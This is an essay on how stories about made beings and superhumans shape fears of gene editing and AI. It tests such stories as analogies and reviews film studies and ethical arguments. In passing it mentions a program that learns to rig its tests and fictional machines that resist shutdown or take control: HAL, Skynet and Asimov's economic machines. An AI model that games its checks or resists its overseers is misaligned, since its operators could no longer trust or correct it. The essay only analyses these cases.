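# How stories about engineered humans and intelligent machines shape fears of genetic engineering and AI

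## The stories, the technologies and how a comparison can be tested

Stories about engineered humans and intelligent machines come up in almost every public argument about altering human genes or building advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The usual examples are Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the film *Gattaca*, and the film machines HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Both scientists and journalists cite them. On 27 November 2018 the biologist David Baltimore opened the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing in Hong Kong. Two days earlier, news media had reported that He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist on the summit's programme, had edited human embryos and that twin girls had been born, the first gene-edited babies. *The Use and Misuse of Brave New World in the CRISPR Debate* (So, 2019) quotes Baltimore's opening remarks, which he began by recalling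 that he had mentioned Huxley's book at the first summit, in 2015, and had urged people to "take to heart the warning implicit in that book".

He also granted that Huxley, writing in 1932, could not have conceived of genome engineering, so it is unclear what exactly the audience should have taken to heart. The National Academies' *Human Genome Editing Summit Kicks Off in Hong Kong* (2018) quotes another comparison from the same address, with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists met to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. Anyone can look up what came of Asilomar, but the World State is fictional and has no historical record to check.

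Whether a story changes what people believe or do is a separate question from whether its comparison with the technology is sound. A story may influence millions of people and be a poor guide to the technology, or be an excellent guide that everyone ignores. A *narrative* is a recurring story pattern, such as a created being turning on its creator, whereas a *comparison*, or analogy, is an argument that because two things share some features, what is true of one is probably true of the other.

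### What the technologies do

Embryo selection means choosing among embryos without altering their genes. A clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and tests a few cells from each embryo, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. For a disease caused by a single faulty gene, the result is fairly clear. Height, intelligence and the risk of heart disease depend on a great many genetic variants with tiny effects, so for these the clinic can offer only a *polygenic score*, a prediction that adds up those effects. The parents can also choose only among the combinations of their own genes found in these embryos, which limits how far selection can go.

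*Germline editing* changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so later generations inherit the change. The best-known tool is CRISPR-Cas9, an enzyme that a laboratory can direct to cut DNA at a chosen place. When the cell repairs the cut, the repair can disable or alter a gene. He Jiankui said that he had tried to disable CCR5, a gene with a role in HIV infection, according to the National Academies' proceedings, *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019). Somatic editing changes cells such as a patient's blood cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Several speakers at the summit preferred embryo testing or somatic editing to germline editing.

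In a talk at the same summit, Feng Zhang of the Broad Institute likened genome editing to finding and correcting a single misspelled word in a large multivolume text. This reassuring comparison suits a disease with one known mutation, but it fits intelligence poorly because there is no single misspelled word to find. A listener who applies it to intelligence anyway comes close to *genetic determinism*, the belief that genes alone fix a person's abilities and fate.

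*Enhancement* means raising a trait above the healthy norm, as opposed to treating disease. The same technique may serve both purposes. *CRISPR, a Crossroads in Genetic Intervention* points out that germline editing could eradicate a disease or produce "designer babies" with traits their parents prefer. In his 2016 essay *Why We Need a Summit on Human Gene Editing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Baltimore called the question of when to permit enhancement more difficult than the questions of safety and therapy. An *engineered human* is a person whose traits somebody deliberately selected or altered, before birth or after. Most such people would be unremarkable. *Superhuman* describes anyone or anything far above the human range in some ability, so a child whose parents chose an embryo without cystic fibrosis is an engineered human but not superhuman.

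The basic technology in AI is the *language model*, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. An *AI agent* is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, rather than only answering as a plain chatbot does. *Superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

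*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of ends that its developers or users did not intend. It requires neither malice nor consciousness, and it can be minor. For example, a program that its developers reward for passing tests may learn to rig them. People fear misalignment on a larger scale. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction, as saying that a misaligned superintelligence "will be motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity". The sentence comes from a work of argument, and its resemblance to a film's tagline is not evidence for or against it.

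The two technologies have very little in common as engineering. An edited embryo becomes a person with rights who takes some twenty years to grow up, while a language model can be copied, retrained or switched off by its developers. People discuss the two together mostly because of stories about made beings, which is a reason to ask how much the comparison depends on those stories.

### Five routes from a story to a debate

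Researchers who study AI stories tend to be confident that these stories have considerable influence. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, members of the AI Narratives project suggest that stories can significantly influence how people develop, regard and regulate new technologies. The Royal Society's *AI narratives*, from the same project, traces the popular picture of AI as an embodied, superhuman intelligence to hundreds of years of storytelling, and a Royal Society workshop report states flatly that narratives have real-world effects. These claims may be true, but "influence" covers at least five different things, and each needs its own evidence.

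The most modest of these is vocabulary. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* When He Jiankui's experiment became public, 122 Chinese scientists wrote in a joint statement that "Pandora's Box has been opened", according to CGTN's *Human gene editing*. Counting such phrases in newspapers and journals will show how common they are and when they spread. More than 500 academic articles about CRISPR allude to *Brave New World*, according to So. A count cannot show that the words changed anyone's view. That requires an experiment in which two groups read the same text, one with the loaded phrase and one without. Such an experiment tests a *frame*, a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations prominent and leaves others out.

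A story can also make one outcome vivid. *Science fiction and ELSI* (2023), by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely, describes how someone in the audience at his lectures on genetic selection inevitably brings up *Gattaca* as an argument against it. When the subject is reviving extinct species, people tell him to remember what happened in *Jurassic Park*. Greely's explanation is that novels and films need conflict to sell, and a new technology is the handiest source of it, so writers imagine many more disasters than successes. He knows of no story in which Victor Frankenstein's methods provide new limbs for the maimed. People tend to judge an outcome more likely when it comes easily to mind, so a steady supply of disaster stories could raise their estimates of the risk. But Greely's evidence is his own lectures, and the people who mention *Gattaca* may have disliked genetic selection before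 they saw the film. A survey that finds more worry among viewers of such films has the same weakness. An experiment avoids it by randomly assigning some participants to watch the film and others to watch something else, then asking everyone to estimate the risk.

A story can also work at a deeper level than either of these, as a template for what the future could be. The sociologist Sheila Jasanoff's term *sociotechnical imaginary* means a shared vision of a technological future that institutions adopt and act on. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare such visions in three texts on AI. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another is a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen promises abundance through unrestrained technology, and the third is a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which wants marginalised communities to have the power to refuse harmful systems.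 They argue that each vision narrows the policies that seem possible. They establish that the visions differ, but the narrowing remains a hypothesis because they use one text per camp and trace no policy decision back to any of them. Better tests would be to ask interviewees to describe the future before anyone has mentioned a film, or to compare documents from before and after a story became famous. Ideas about the future also have other sources. Greely's book about making eggs and sperm from skin cells, for example, grew out of one sentence in a colleague's conference talk in 2010.

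Advocates and officials also use stories deliberately to serve their own purposes, and not always as warnings. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, Andreessen mentions Frankenstein and the Terminator to make cautious people seem backward. Stories also appear in official documents. Kanta Dihal of the Cambridge project found it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report had referred to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which Asimov devised so that they could go wrong and give him a plot. Historians could use dated drafts, minutes and testimony to investigate whether the reference made any difference to the Navy. They would need to ask when officials first encountered the story, what they thought before then, and whether they would have made the same decision without it.

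The last route exists only for AI, because language models learn from text that includes novels and screenplays about murderous computers, along with decades of commentary on them. Sarah Dillon, who helped lead the Cambridge project, was asking "Who is telling AI its narratives?" before the present generation of models. In principle this is the easiest route to test properly. Developers can train two copies of a model on the same material, add the stories to one copy only, and compare how the copies behave. No one can run that experiment on people who have already seen films like *The Terminator*. The difficulty is knowing whether a result from a small or artificial training run carries over to the models that companies sell.

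### What a quotation proves

A citation of *Brave New World* is rather weak evidence that the book moved the writer who cites it. Writers may have other reasons to cite it, according to So. The title lends itself to wordplay and lets them bring in Shakespeare, who coined the phrase. Citing the book has also become standard practice, and some who cite it may never have read it. Others cite it only to complain that everyone does, or to say that its future is absurd.

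It is hard to tell whether Huxley's novel influenced Baltimore. His 2016 essay traces the first summit to a January 2015 meeting in Napa, California, where scientists and ethicists worried that someone might use gene editing prematurely. The essay gives Huxley one paragraph, and every reason for holding the summit would remain without it, which suggests the reference is ornamental. But Baltimore, who was born in 1938, could have absorbed the novel long before CRISPR and worried more readily because of it, and no reading of the essay could rule that out. People can also take their whole picture of AI from a film and never name it, so counting quotations overstates influence in some places and misses it in others.

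In an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), summarised by Gentner (2025) in *Analogy*, participants started with a case to make and then looked for a story to support it. The researchers gave people who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park* a situation parallel to the plot of one of them, and asked for a persuasive analogy. When the situation resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film. When it shared only the underlying pattern, 30 per cent did. Participants thought of the film largely because of surface similarities, which are a poor guide to whether a comparison is sound.

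### A test in four steps

An analogy isn't necessarily stronger because the two things have more in common, since a real similarity can have nothing to do with the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be silly to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

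In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed setting out a comparison as a table, with the familiar case in one column and the case in question in the other. The rows show the similarities and differences between the cases, and each column shows what causes what within one case. For a good argument, she required that the shared features be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and that the second case not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Paul Bartha's looser version, from 2010, requires a clear connection in the familiar case between the shared features and the inferred one, and some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the other case. Applying these requirements to fears about a technology takes four steps.

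1. List the features that the story and the real case share.
2. List the differences.
3. Name the cause that produces the feared outcome in the story.
4. Ask whether that cause is present in the real case.

Scientists don't always require a known cause before they draw a conclusion from a comparison. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause that linked this property to the other twelve. The guess was reasonable, but Franklin then called for an experiment to test it. Nobody can run the experiment when the feared outcome is a catastrophe, so the comparison has to depend more on a known cause.

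Hesse's familiar cases are real systems, such as fluids or sound waves, whose causes physicists have measured, but events in a novel happen because the author wanted them to. In the step about causes, the reader therefore has to find something in the plot that would also operate in the real world, and the evidence that it would has to come from history, biology or engineering. In *Brave New World* one candidate is a government that manufactures everybody's children. A comparison with the book can give readers a reason to look for such a power, but not evidence that it would succeed. Where the real case does not exist yet, as with superintelligence, the answer to the final step may be that nobody knows, which leaves open whether the feared outcome would happen.

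The old picture of the atom as a small solar system is a good first test, because physicists know how accurate it turned out to be. Here are the two lists in Hesse's form.

| | Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Sun, with about 99.9% of the mass | Nucleus, with more than 99.9% of the mass |
| Outer bodies | Planets | Electrons |
| Pull toward the centre | Gravity, GMm/r² | Electrical attraction, kZe²/r² |
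| Between outer bodies | Weak attraction | Repulsion |
| Electric charge of outer bodies | Practically none | One unit each |
| Laws of motion | Newton's, very nearly | Quantum mechanics |

In both formulas *r* is the distance from the centre, so doubling the distance cuts the pull to a quarter. The other letters stand for the masses, the charges and two constants of nature. The electrical law came partly from a comparison with gravity. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell of uniform density, and suggested that electricity must weaken with distance as gravity does.

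Suppose we compare an atom to the solar system and conclude that the atom's centre holds on to its outer bodies. In the solar system, an attraction toward the centre causes this. The atom also has such an attraction, so the inference is sound. The electrical pull between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational pull between them, but the conclusion does not depend on that difference.

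The comparison with planets fails when it is used to conclude that electrons travel round the nucleus in lasting orbits. A planet stays in orbit because it loses almost no energy. By the physics of 1900, an orbiting electron would constantly give off light, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus, in hydrogen within about a hundred-billionth of a second. Atoms last, so electrons can't orbit as planets do. In quantum mechanics, an electron in an atom has no track, only probabilities of being found in different places. Its energy can take only certain values, which is why atoms emit light at sharply separate frequencies. Some nineteenth-century physicists had compared atoms to tuning forks and searched those frequencies for a tuning fork's pattern, but that comparison failed too. Physicists gave up the planetary orbits but kept the inverse-square law.

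## What fiction about made and superhuman beings contains

The works fall into two traditions, one about made beings and the other about superhuman people, which have overlapped from early on. Adaptations often change the cause of the harm in a famous story, so it needs checking. In the 1931 film of *Frankenstein*, for example, the monster has a criminal's brain, a detail that is not in Mary Shelley's book.

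### Made beings

People imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build one. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* begins with Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden attendants who can think and speak and who serve him loyally. In the Middle Ages, scholars such as Roger Bacon were rumoured to have made a bronze head that could answer any question. Those stories end in mishaps and the destruction of the head, and their moral is that mortals shouldn't have such power.

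The golem of Jewish legend is a man made of clay and brought to life by holy words. In a version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, a clay servant grows taller every day, until his master can no longer reach the word on his forehead that keeps him alive. The master orders the servant to help him take off his boots, wipes out a letter when the servant bends down, and is crushed to death by the falling clay. The golem bears no ill will, but his master has let him grow too large to stop safely. The more famous story of the golem of Prague, whom Rabbi Judah Loew makes to protect the city's Jews, first appeared in print in the 1830s, more than two centuries after the rabbi's death.

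Shelley published *Frankenstein* anonymously in 1818. Victor Frankenstein, a student, gives life to a creature built from parts of corpses and runs away from it in disgust. The creature teaches himself to speak and read, finds that people hate him on sight, and takes revenge by killing people Victor loves. He turns violent because he was abandoned, and he tells Victor that "misery made me a fiend". Later versions supplied other causes. An 1823 stage play, *Presumption*, made the creature mute, so he could no longer explain himself. In her introduction to the 1831 edition, Shelley wrote that any human attempt to imitate the Creator's work would be supremely frightful. The 1931 film gave the creature a criminal's brain. Someone who warns of "Frankenstein" may therefore mean a neglected creature, a presumptuous inventor or a defective part, and each calls for different precautions.

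The novel has only one creature, whose quarrel is mainly with one man, although the Royal Society report treats it as the model for stories in which creations rise up against humanity. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) depicts a general uprising. A factory makes artificial workers out of synthetic living matter and sells them to employers and armies, until human beings have almost nothing left to do. The robots revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Exploitation is the main cause of the revolt, but Čapek also blames shareholders who won't cut production, governments that want soldiers, and a factory scientist who has secretly made some of the robots more human.

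Isaac Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the expectation that every such creation will turn on its maker. He wrote about robots as industrial products with built-in safeguards. His Three Laws require a robot, in order of priority, to avoid harming a human being or letting one come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect itself. In "Runaround" (1942), the danger comes from conflicting instructions. Two engineers on Mercury casually send an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Because the order is weak and the robot's instinct for self-preservation is unusually strong, it circles the pool at the distance where the two balance, while the men's protection against the heat runs down. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world economy quietly push their opponents out of influential positions. They do this for humanity's good, not because of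 a malfunction, and nobody can overrule them.

Conflicting orders are also the usual explanation for HAL 9000's behavior, though that explanation comes more from the books than the film. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer that runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter reports a fault that turns out not to exist. Two astronauts plan to disconnect it, and it kills one of them and three sleeping colleagues before the other shuts it down. Kubrick leaves the motive open. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel alongside the screenplay, explained that the mission's planners had told HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, and HAL could not reconcile this with its duty to report accurately. Someone who knows only the film could equally conclude that HAL was proud of its record or afraid of disconnection.

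In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet has started a nuclear war and is exterminating the survivors. It sends a robot with human skin back to 1984 to kill the woman whose son will lead the resistance. Skynet started the war because it saw all people as rivals and a threat, and it had the means because they had put it in charge of their weapons. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet attacked when its operators tried to switch it off.

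According to the Royal Society report, many British news outlets illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator. This is the wrong machine to show, because the robot carries out the orders of Skynet, which makes the decisions and has no body. The workshops' explanation for the human-shaped machines is partly practical, since film needs bodies and actors are good at playing people. Writers also tend to imagine machines doing human jobs and to model anything intelligent on human beings. Exceptions without bodies include the failing global system in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" and the benevolent Minds that govern Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

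### Superhuman people

H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896) belongs in this line mostly because of its films. A shipwrecked man comes to an island where Moreau, a surgeon, cuts animals into human shape and keeps them obedient through pain and a chanted Law. One of his victims kills him, and the rest slowly turn back into beasts. Moreau's unchecked cruelty causes the disaster. He operates on bodies and leaves heredity alone, and his creatures are less than human. Paramount's version, *Island of Lost Souls* (1933), added heredity. *The Devil in Our DNA* (Kirby, 2007) recounts that the film's Moreau works on the "germplasm", an old word for hereditary material. The studio invited the biologist Julian Huxley onto the set to vouch for the science. Huxley supported eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling heredity, which Francis Galton had named in 1883.

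Julian's younger brother Aldous had published *Brave New World* the year before. In the novel, a World State grows its citizens in bottles, assigns them to castes before birth, and keeps them content with conditioning and a drug called soma. John, who grew up outside this system, comes to London, cannot bear life there and hangs himself. The harm in the novel comes from state control. In *The Modern Synthesis*, Clayton (2023) traces the bottles to "Daedalus", a 1923 essay in which the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, a friend of both brothers, foresaw babies growing outside the womb.

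Clayton argues that people have largely misread *Brave New World* as a warning against science. Huxley liked biologists, filled his early novels with affectionate satire of them, and wrote in 1925 that he would rather be the physicist Michael Faraday than Shakespeare. This is good evidence of his view of scientists but weaker evidence about the book, since a man can admire biologists and still dread what a government would do with their work. Clayton also points out that none of the changes made to people in the novel are heritable, so the State has to engineer and condition every generation afresh. The novel therefore contains no germline editing. It also contains hardly any superhumans, since the technicians deliberately stunt the lower castes and the highest caste is merely clever.

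Olaf Stapledon's novel *Odd John* (1935) is about superhumans whom nobody engineered. John, a boy with a mind far beyond anyone else's, gathers others like himself and founds a colony on a Pacific island. When the great powers send warships, the colonists destroy the island and themselves. The cause is rivalry between two kinds of human being, and the colonists share the guilt because they had earlier killed the island's inhabitants. Kirby (2000), in *The New Eugenics in Cinema*, distinguishes eugenics, in which people steer heredity, from stories in which evolution produces a higher species by itself. *Odd John* belongs to the second group.

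The first superhero comics featured both dangerous and helpful superhumans. In "The Reign of the Superman" (1933), an amateur story by Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, a scientist's chemical gives a destitute man mental powers, and he tries to rule the world. Five years later, Siegel and Shuster gave the name Superman to a hero from another planet who protects the weak. Captain America, who first appeared in a comic with a March 1941 cover date, is an enhanced human in the strict sense. An American army scientist injects a frail volunteer with a serum, a Nazi agent kills the scientist, and the volunteer fights the Nazis. The enhancement is beneficial in this story, and the harm comes from the enemy. Hollywood was portraying enhancement as harmful at the time. Kirby lists films such as *The Mad Monster* (1942) and *Revenge of the Zombies* (1943), in which Nazi-like scientists try to create super-soldiers.

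In the 1967 episode "Space Seed" of the television series *Star Trek*, the crew of the starship Enterprise revive Khan, an ambitious superhuman. He belonged to a group of superhumans who seized power in some forty countries in the 1990s and brought about the Eugenics Wars. He tries to take the ship, fails, and accepts exile on an empty planet. Khan's makers assumed that they could raise ability without raising ambition, so the conflict again comes from rivalry. Khan was a product of selective breeding in the episode, but the scriptwriters made him a product of genetic engineering in the film *The Wrath of Khan* (1982), after biologists had learned to combine DNA from different species.

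The harm in Andrew Niccol's film *Gattaca* (1997) is genetic discrimination, which is illegal but universal, and no tyrant imposes it. Employers hire by DNA, so Vincent, who was conceived without genetic help, borrows an enhanced man's identity to get a job in space flight. A murder investigation nearly exposes him, but he keeps his secret and leaves on a rocket. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* (Ogbunugafor and Edge, 2022) calls the film a canonical reference in modern controversies over genetics.

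In a 2000 article, Kirby interprets *Gattaca* as an attack on the belief that genes determine how well a person will do a job, rather than on genetic technology. Kirby argues that hiring by DNA makes sense only if this belief is true. The unenhanced Vincent outperforms his enhanced colleagues, which shows that the belief is false and the discrimination unjustified. Irene, an enhanced colleague with a raised risk of heart trouble, thinks the risk determines her future until Vincent's example changes her mind. When Vincent's parents plan their second child, enhancement is offered by a polite geneticist, not imposed by a mad scientist. He removes baldness and short-sightedness along with disease, and when the parents ask whether to leave a few things to chance, he persuades them not to.

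The geneticist Lee Silver complained that the film had set up a straw man, a determinism that no geneticist he knew believed in. Kirby answers by quoting prominent geneticists, including James Watson, who said that "in large measure, our fate is in our genes". That addresses Silver's claim about his colleagues, but a better objection is that a society can discriminate by genes without believing in determinism. An insurer who charges by average risk needs only a modest statistical difference between groups, and in the film a school turns Vincent away because insuring him would cost too much. Vincent does outperform everyone, but that is because Niccol wrote him that way.

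### Where the two lines meet

The creature in Shelley's *Frankenstein* is already both made and superhuman. He is about eight feet tall, faster and hardier than any man, and he asks Victor for a mate. Victor starts to make one but tears her apart because he fears the pair will have children and found "a race of devils". The first beings called robots, in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, are also made of living matter, so they are closer to engineered humans than to computers.

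Early film-makers strengthened the connection by changing Victor's motive. In the novel he wants to defeat death, but according to Kirby, in Thomas Edison's *Frankenstein* (1910) and its successor *Life Without Soul* he wants to create a perfect human being. The artificial man in the German serial *Homunculus* (1916) is handsome, elegant and brilliant, but he is a monster because he has no soul. Kirby finds that such films, over a century, accept that technology could perfect human beings but condemn anyone who tries. He supports this with well-chosen examples rather than a count, and Captain America shows that comics, at least, did not always share this attitude.

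### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, is the most cited attempt to classify stories about AI. It is based on a survey of 300 works of fiction and nonfiction, so a futurist's forecast could count alongside a film. The Cambridge project they both belong to concentrated at first on the English-speaking West. According to the Royal Society report, AI appears in Japanese fiction more often as a friend or tool than as a servant or slave.

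Cave and Dihal found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will give them much longer lives, and fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life without work, and fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people might then no longer need one another. Finally, they hope AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will turn against its owners. This classification covers the range of things people have imagined, but the 300 works don't show how common each hope or fear is among stories in general, let alone among readers.

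Control connects each hope to its fear. A machine that does all the work would give people ease while they direct it, but make them obsolete once they no longer do. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, also from the Royal Society workshops, likewise identified control, or its loss, as a recurring motif in films about AI.

Nobody designed these pairs for engineered humans, but it is easy enough to try them.

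| Pair | Nearest stories of altered people | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality and inhumanity | Homunculus, perfect and soulless | An embryo has no earlier identity to lose |
| Ease and obsolescence | The stunted workers of *Brave New World*; Vincent, a janitor before his fraud | Parents rarely want a child to save them work |
| Gratification and alienation | The World State's contented citizens | A child made to please its parents has wishes of its own |
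| Dominance and uprising | Captain America; Khan | In *Gattaca* the enhanced are already on top and needn't revolt |

Of the fears about intelligent machines, obsolescence carries over best to engineered humans. In *Gattaca*, Vincent loses his place to other people's engineered children instead of to a machine. The fear of inhumanity needs some adjustment. A person who merges with a machine may fear that he will stop being himself, but in later films, as Kirby describes them, the worry about an engineered child is whether the child is authentic. Long life can also bring persecution, a danger that the pairing of immortality with inhumanity leaves out. In Robert Heinlein's *Methuselah's Children*, which Greely uses as an example, families who have bred for longevity often live past 150, and everyone else persecutes them to get a technological secret that doesn't exist.

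The larger failure of Cave and Dihal's scheme is its claim that keeping control is what keeps a hope from turning into a fear. The World State has complete control over the people it makes, and that is what is wrong with it. An engineered human is a person, so a design that guaranteed obedience would be a kind of slavery. The scheme's pairs of hopes and fears also cover what the users of a technology may gain or suffer, but leave out wrongs done to the made being, which are common in stories about altered people. In Nancy Kress's *Beggars* trilogy, society discriminates against the enhanced, the reverse of *Gattaca*. *Genetics in the X-Men film franchise* (Grimsted, Krizner and colleagues, 2024) coded all thirteen films of that series and found that its genetically different heroes stand in for Black and queer people as targets of prejudice. The scheme leaves out such wrongs in AI stories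 too, since Victor's creature and Čapek's robots also have grievances.

### Counting films and episodes

A survey of only famous examples would mostly find disasters. Gibbons, Stovall and Clayton (2021) avoided this in *Genetics in Film and TV, 1912–2020* by assembling 238 films and 537 television episodes with genetic themes. They used Wikipedia plot summaries to code 109 variables, including whether a work presented genetics as beneficial, risky or mixed. *DNA Doesn’t Lie*, which applied the same method to one crime series, repeats their reason for using these summaries, which is that volunteers write them and so include what viewers found worth mentioning.

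According to Vanderbilt University's account of the study, *Attitudes toward genetics across 100 years of film and television* (2022), 70.6 per cent of the films presented genetics as risky, but only 42.7 per cent of the television episodes did. Among films, the share was 74 per cent for horror and science fiction and 20 per cent for drama. With period and medium held constant, horror was "15 times more likely" than action to present genetics as risky. This figure must refer to odds, because action was nearly evenly split and fifteen times 50 per cent is impossible. Odds of 15 to 1 equal a probability of about 94 per cent. Drama had a third of action's odds, which gives a probability of roughly 25 per cent.

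Fiction showed genetics as risky less often in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1970s and 1980s. With medium and genre held constant, works from 1970 to 1989 did so 90 per cent more often than works from the 2000s, and works from the 2010s did so a third less often than those from the 2000s. Portrayals thus grew milder even as the technology became more powerful with the arrival of CRISPR editing in the 2010s. Between 1912 and 1949, fiction usually showed eugenics in a good light, often in openly racist plots in which clever white characters defeat their enemies and pass on their superiority. Eugenics faded as a theme after the Second World War. Slobogin, Tellis and colleagues (2025) report in *A decade of research on genetic privacy* that it returned in the 2010s, mostly in stories about enhanced children, athletes and soldiers.

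This seems to conflict with Kirby's finding that a century of films condemned all tampering. The difference is partly because Kirby chose science fiction, while the Vanderbilt team included every genre. His own 2000 article mentions a film made to promote eugenics, *Heredity* (1915), and one made to oppose it, *The Regeneration of Margaret* (1916). The two findings also concern different things, since a film could endorse choosing the right spouse and still portray laboratory work as horrifying.

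These stories portray scientists more negatively than the science itself. Domaradzki (2023), in *From evil demiurge to caring hero*, watched 145 films from 1953 to 2018 that feature a geneticist. Of the geneticists, 74.2 per cent were ethically insensitive and 18.9 per cent murdered somebody. About half died, while 2.9 per cent were arrested or imprisoned, so retribution seldom came through the legal system. Kinder portraits, such as the caring physician, have become more common in recent decades. The exact percentages deserve less trust than the general picture because Domaradzki did all the coding himself, most of the films were American, and "ethically insensitive" is a subjective category.

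### Why so many of the stories end badly

*Star Trek* illustrates Greely's point that fiction needs conflict. Its creator, Gene Roddenberry, imagined a peaceful future without want. His writers, directors and network concluded, rightly in Greely's opinion, that this wouldn't hold viewers, so the Klingons were added as enemies. Real societies mostly muddle through, which doesn't sell tickets. Stories of catastrophe also have old models, such as Eve's apple and Pandora's jar, in which someone reaches for forbidden knowledge and everyone suffers. A commercial reason also emerged from the Royal Society workshops. Studios approve new films because they resemble earlier successes, which helps to explain how *The Terminator* (1984) became a franchise with a sixth instalment due in 2019.

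But conflict doesn't have to come from the technology. In medical dramas it can come from illness, with genetics as the cure. Slobogin and colleagues describe a survey of American medical dramas from 1961 to 2019, which found that these shows were among the strongest advocates of genetic medicine in popular culture. Another study, of 32 episodes, found that medical dramas tend to support genetic screening as a private choice while condemning eugenics. In Captain America, the conflict comes from fighting Nazis, so the story doesn't need the serum to be flawed. Greely's account therefore fits science fiction and horror best, because the invention is usually the subject. Those are also the genres that people quote in debates about the future.

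A bias toward disaster isn't always harmful. Some participants in the Royal Society workshops thought public fear was part of the reason the nuclear power industry became careful about safety. Others recalled that the argument over the safety of genetically modified crops got mixed up with one about corporate power. These are recollections by people who took part in those debates, and they don't separate the effect of stories from that of Hiroshima or Chernobyl.

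Counting what films contain can't show whether they shape public attitudes or reflect them. If risky portrayals decline, the films may have reassured the public, or a calmer public may have stopped paying to see such films. Jay Clayton, who led the Vanderbilt group, says that these images "both shape and reflect" attitudes. In a corpus like Vanderbilt's, a film that almost nobody saw also counts as much as a blockbuster. Coding a portrayal as "risky" doesn't record what viewers took from the story either. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* describes people using fiction as a device to think with. One of its examples is *Orphan Black*, a television series about women who discover that somebody cloned them for unknown reasons. A coder could mark that premise as sinister. But one clone is a police detective, another a scientist and a third a drug addict, so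 a viewer may come away less inclined to believe that genes determine how a person's life turns out.

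## Philosophical arguments that superhuman people would be dangerous

A novelist can make superhuman people seize power by writing the scene, but philosophers and lawyers who oppose creating such people need premises. Five of their arguments recur. Leon Kass and Jürgen Habermas worry mainly about the engineered child, while Francis Fukuyama, Nicholas Agar, and the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi worry mainly about everyone else. Several of these arguments have little to do with superhuman ability, and several don't depend on the stories cited to support them.

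### Kass on repugnance

Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, argues for a ban on human cloning, which had become a real possibility after British scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. He observes that the idea repels almost everyone, and says that repugnance sometimes expresses a wisdom that nobody can fully put into words. His examples include incest between a father and a consenting daughter, eating human flesh and mutilating a corpse. He puts cloning in the same class and concludes that the burden of proof falls entirely on those who want to allow it.

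Kass admits that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. The best reply builds on that admission by pointing out that many white Americans once felt revulsion at marriage between black and white people and thought the feeling needed no defence. We need reasons to tell that revulsion apart from the wise kind, and our judgment then rests on those reasons rather than on the feeling. Kass's examples also include rape and murder, but anyone can explain why those are wrong. Incest between consenting adults is a better example for him, because most people still condemn it after they run out of arguments.

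Kass also argues that a clone would grow up in the shadow of someone who had already lived with the same genes. He says cloning would turn having a child into manufacturing one and give the makers too much power over what they make. He also objects that any attempt would be an unethical experiment on the future child, since scientists transferred 277 nuclei to get one live cloned lamb. That last objection doesn't depend on disgust or a story, but it would no longer apply if cloning became safe.

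Kass lists "the Frankensteinian hubris to create human life" among the things that repel people about cloning, but Mary Shelley's novel fits his argument awkwardly. An essay on the novel in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and ethics that has also published Kass, points out that Victor feels no repugnance while he is building the creature. He feels it only when the creature is in front of him, and he directs it at the creature instead of at what he has done. According to the essay, Kass means revulsion at the act of cloning, not at clones. But Victor doesn't separate the two, and real people might not either. A child who learned that most of the country found her conception revolting would have good reason to feel the psychological burden that Kass predicts.

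Kass relies more heavily on fiction when he turns from cloning to the remaking of human nature. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, a 2001 New Republic essay that he also submitted to Congress in support of a cloning ban, he grants that Huxley's novel is science fiction, that Prozac is not yet soma, and that MTV is not quite the "feelies", Huxley's films with physical sensations. But he finds the similarities disquieting, especially because the technologies are so young. In a 2002 book, he predicts that mastery over human nature will almost certainly leave people feeble, drugged and contented, and he tells readers to read *Brave New World*, C. S. Lewis and Nietzsche, "and then read the newspapers".

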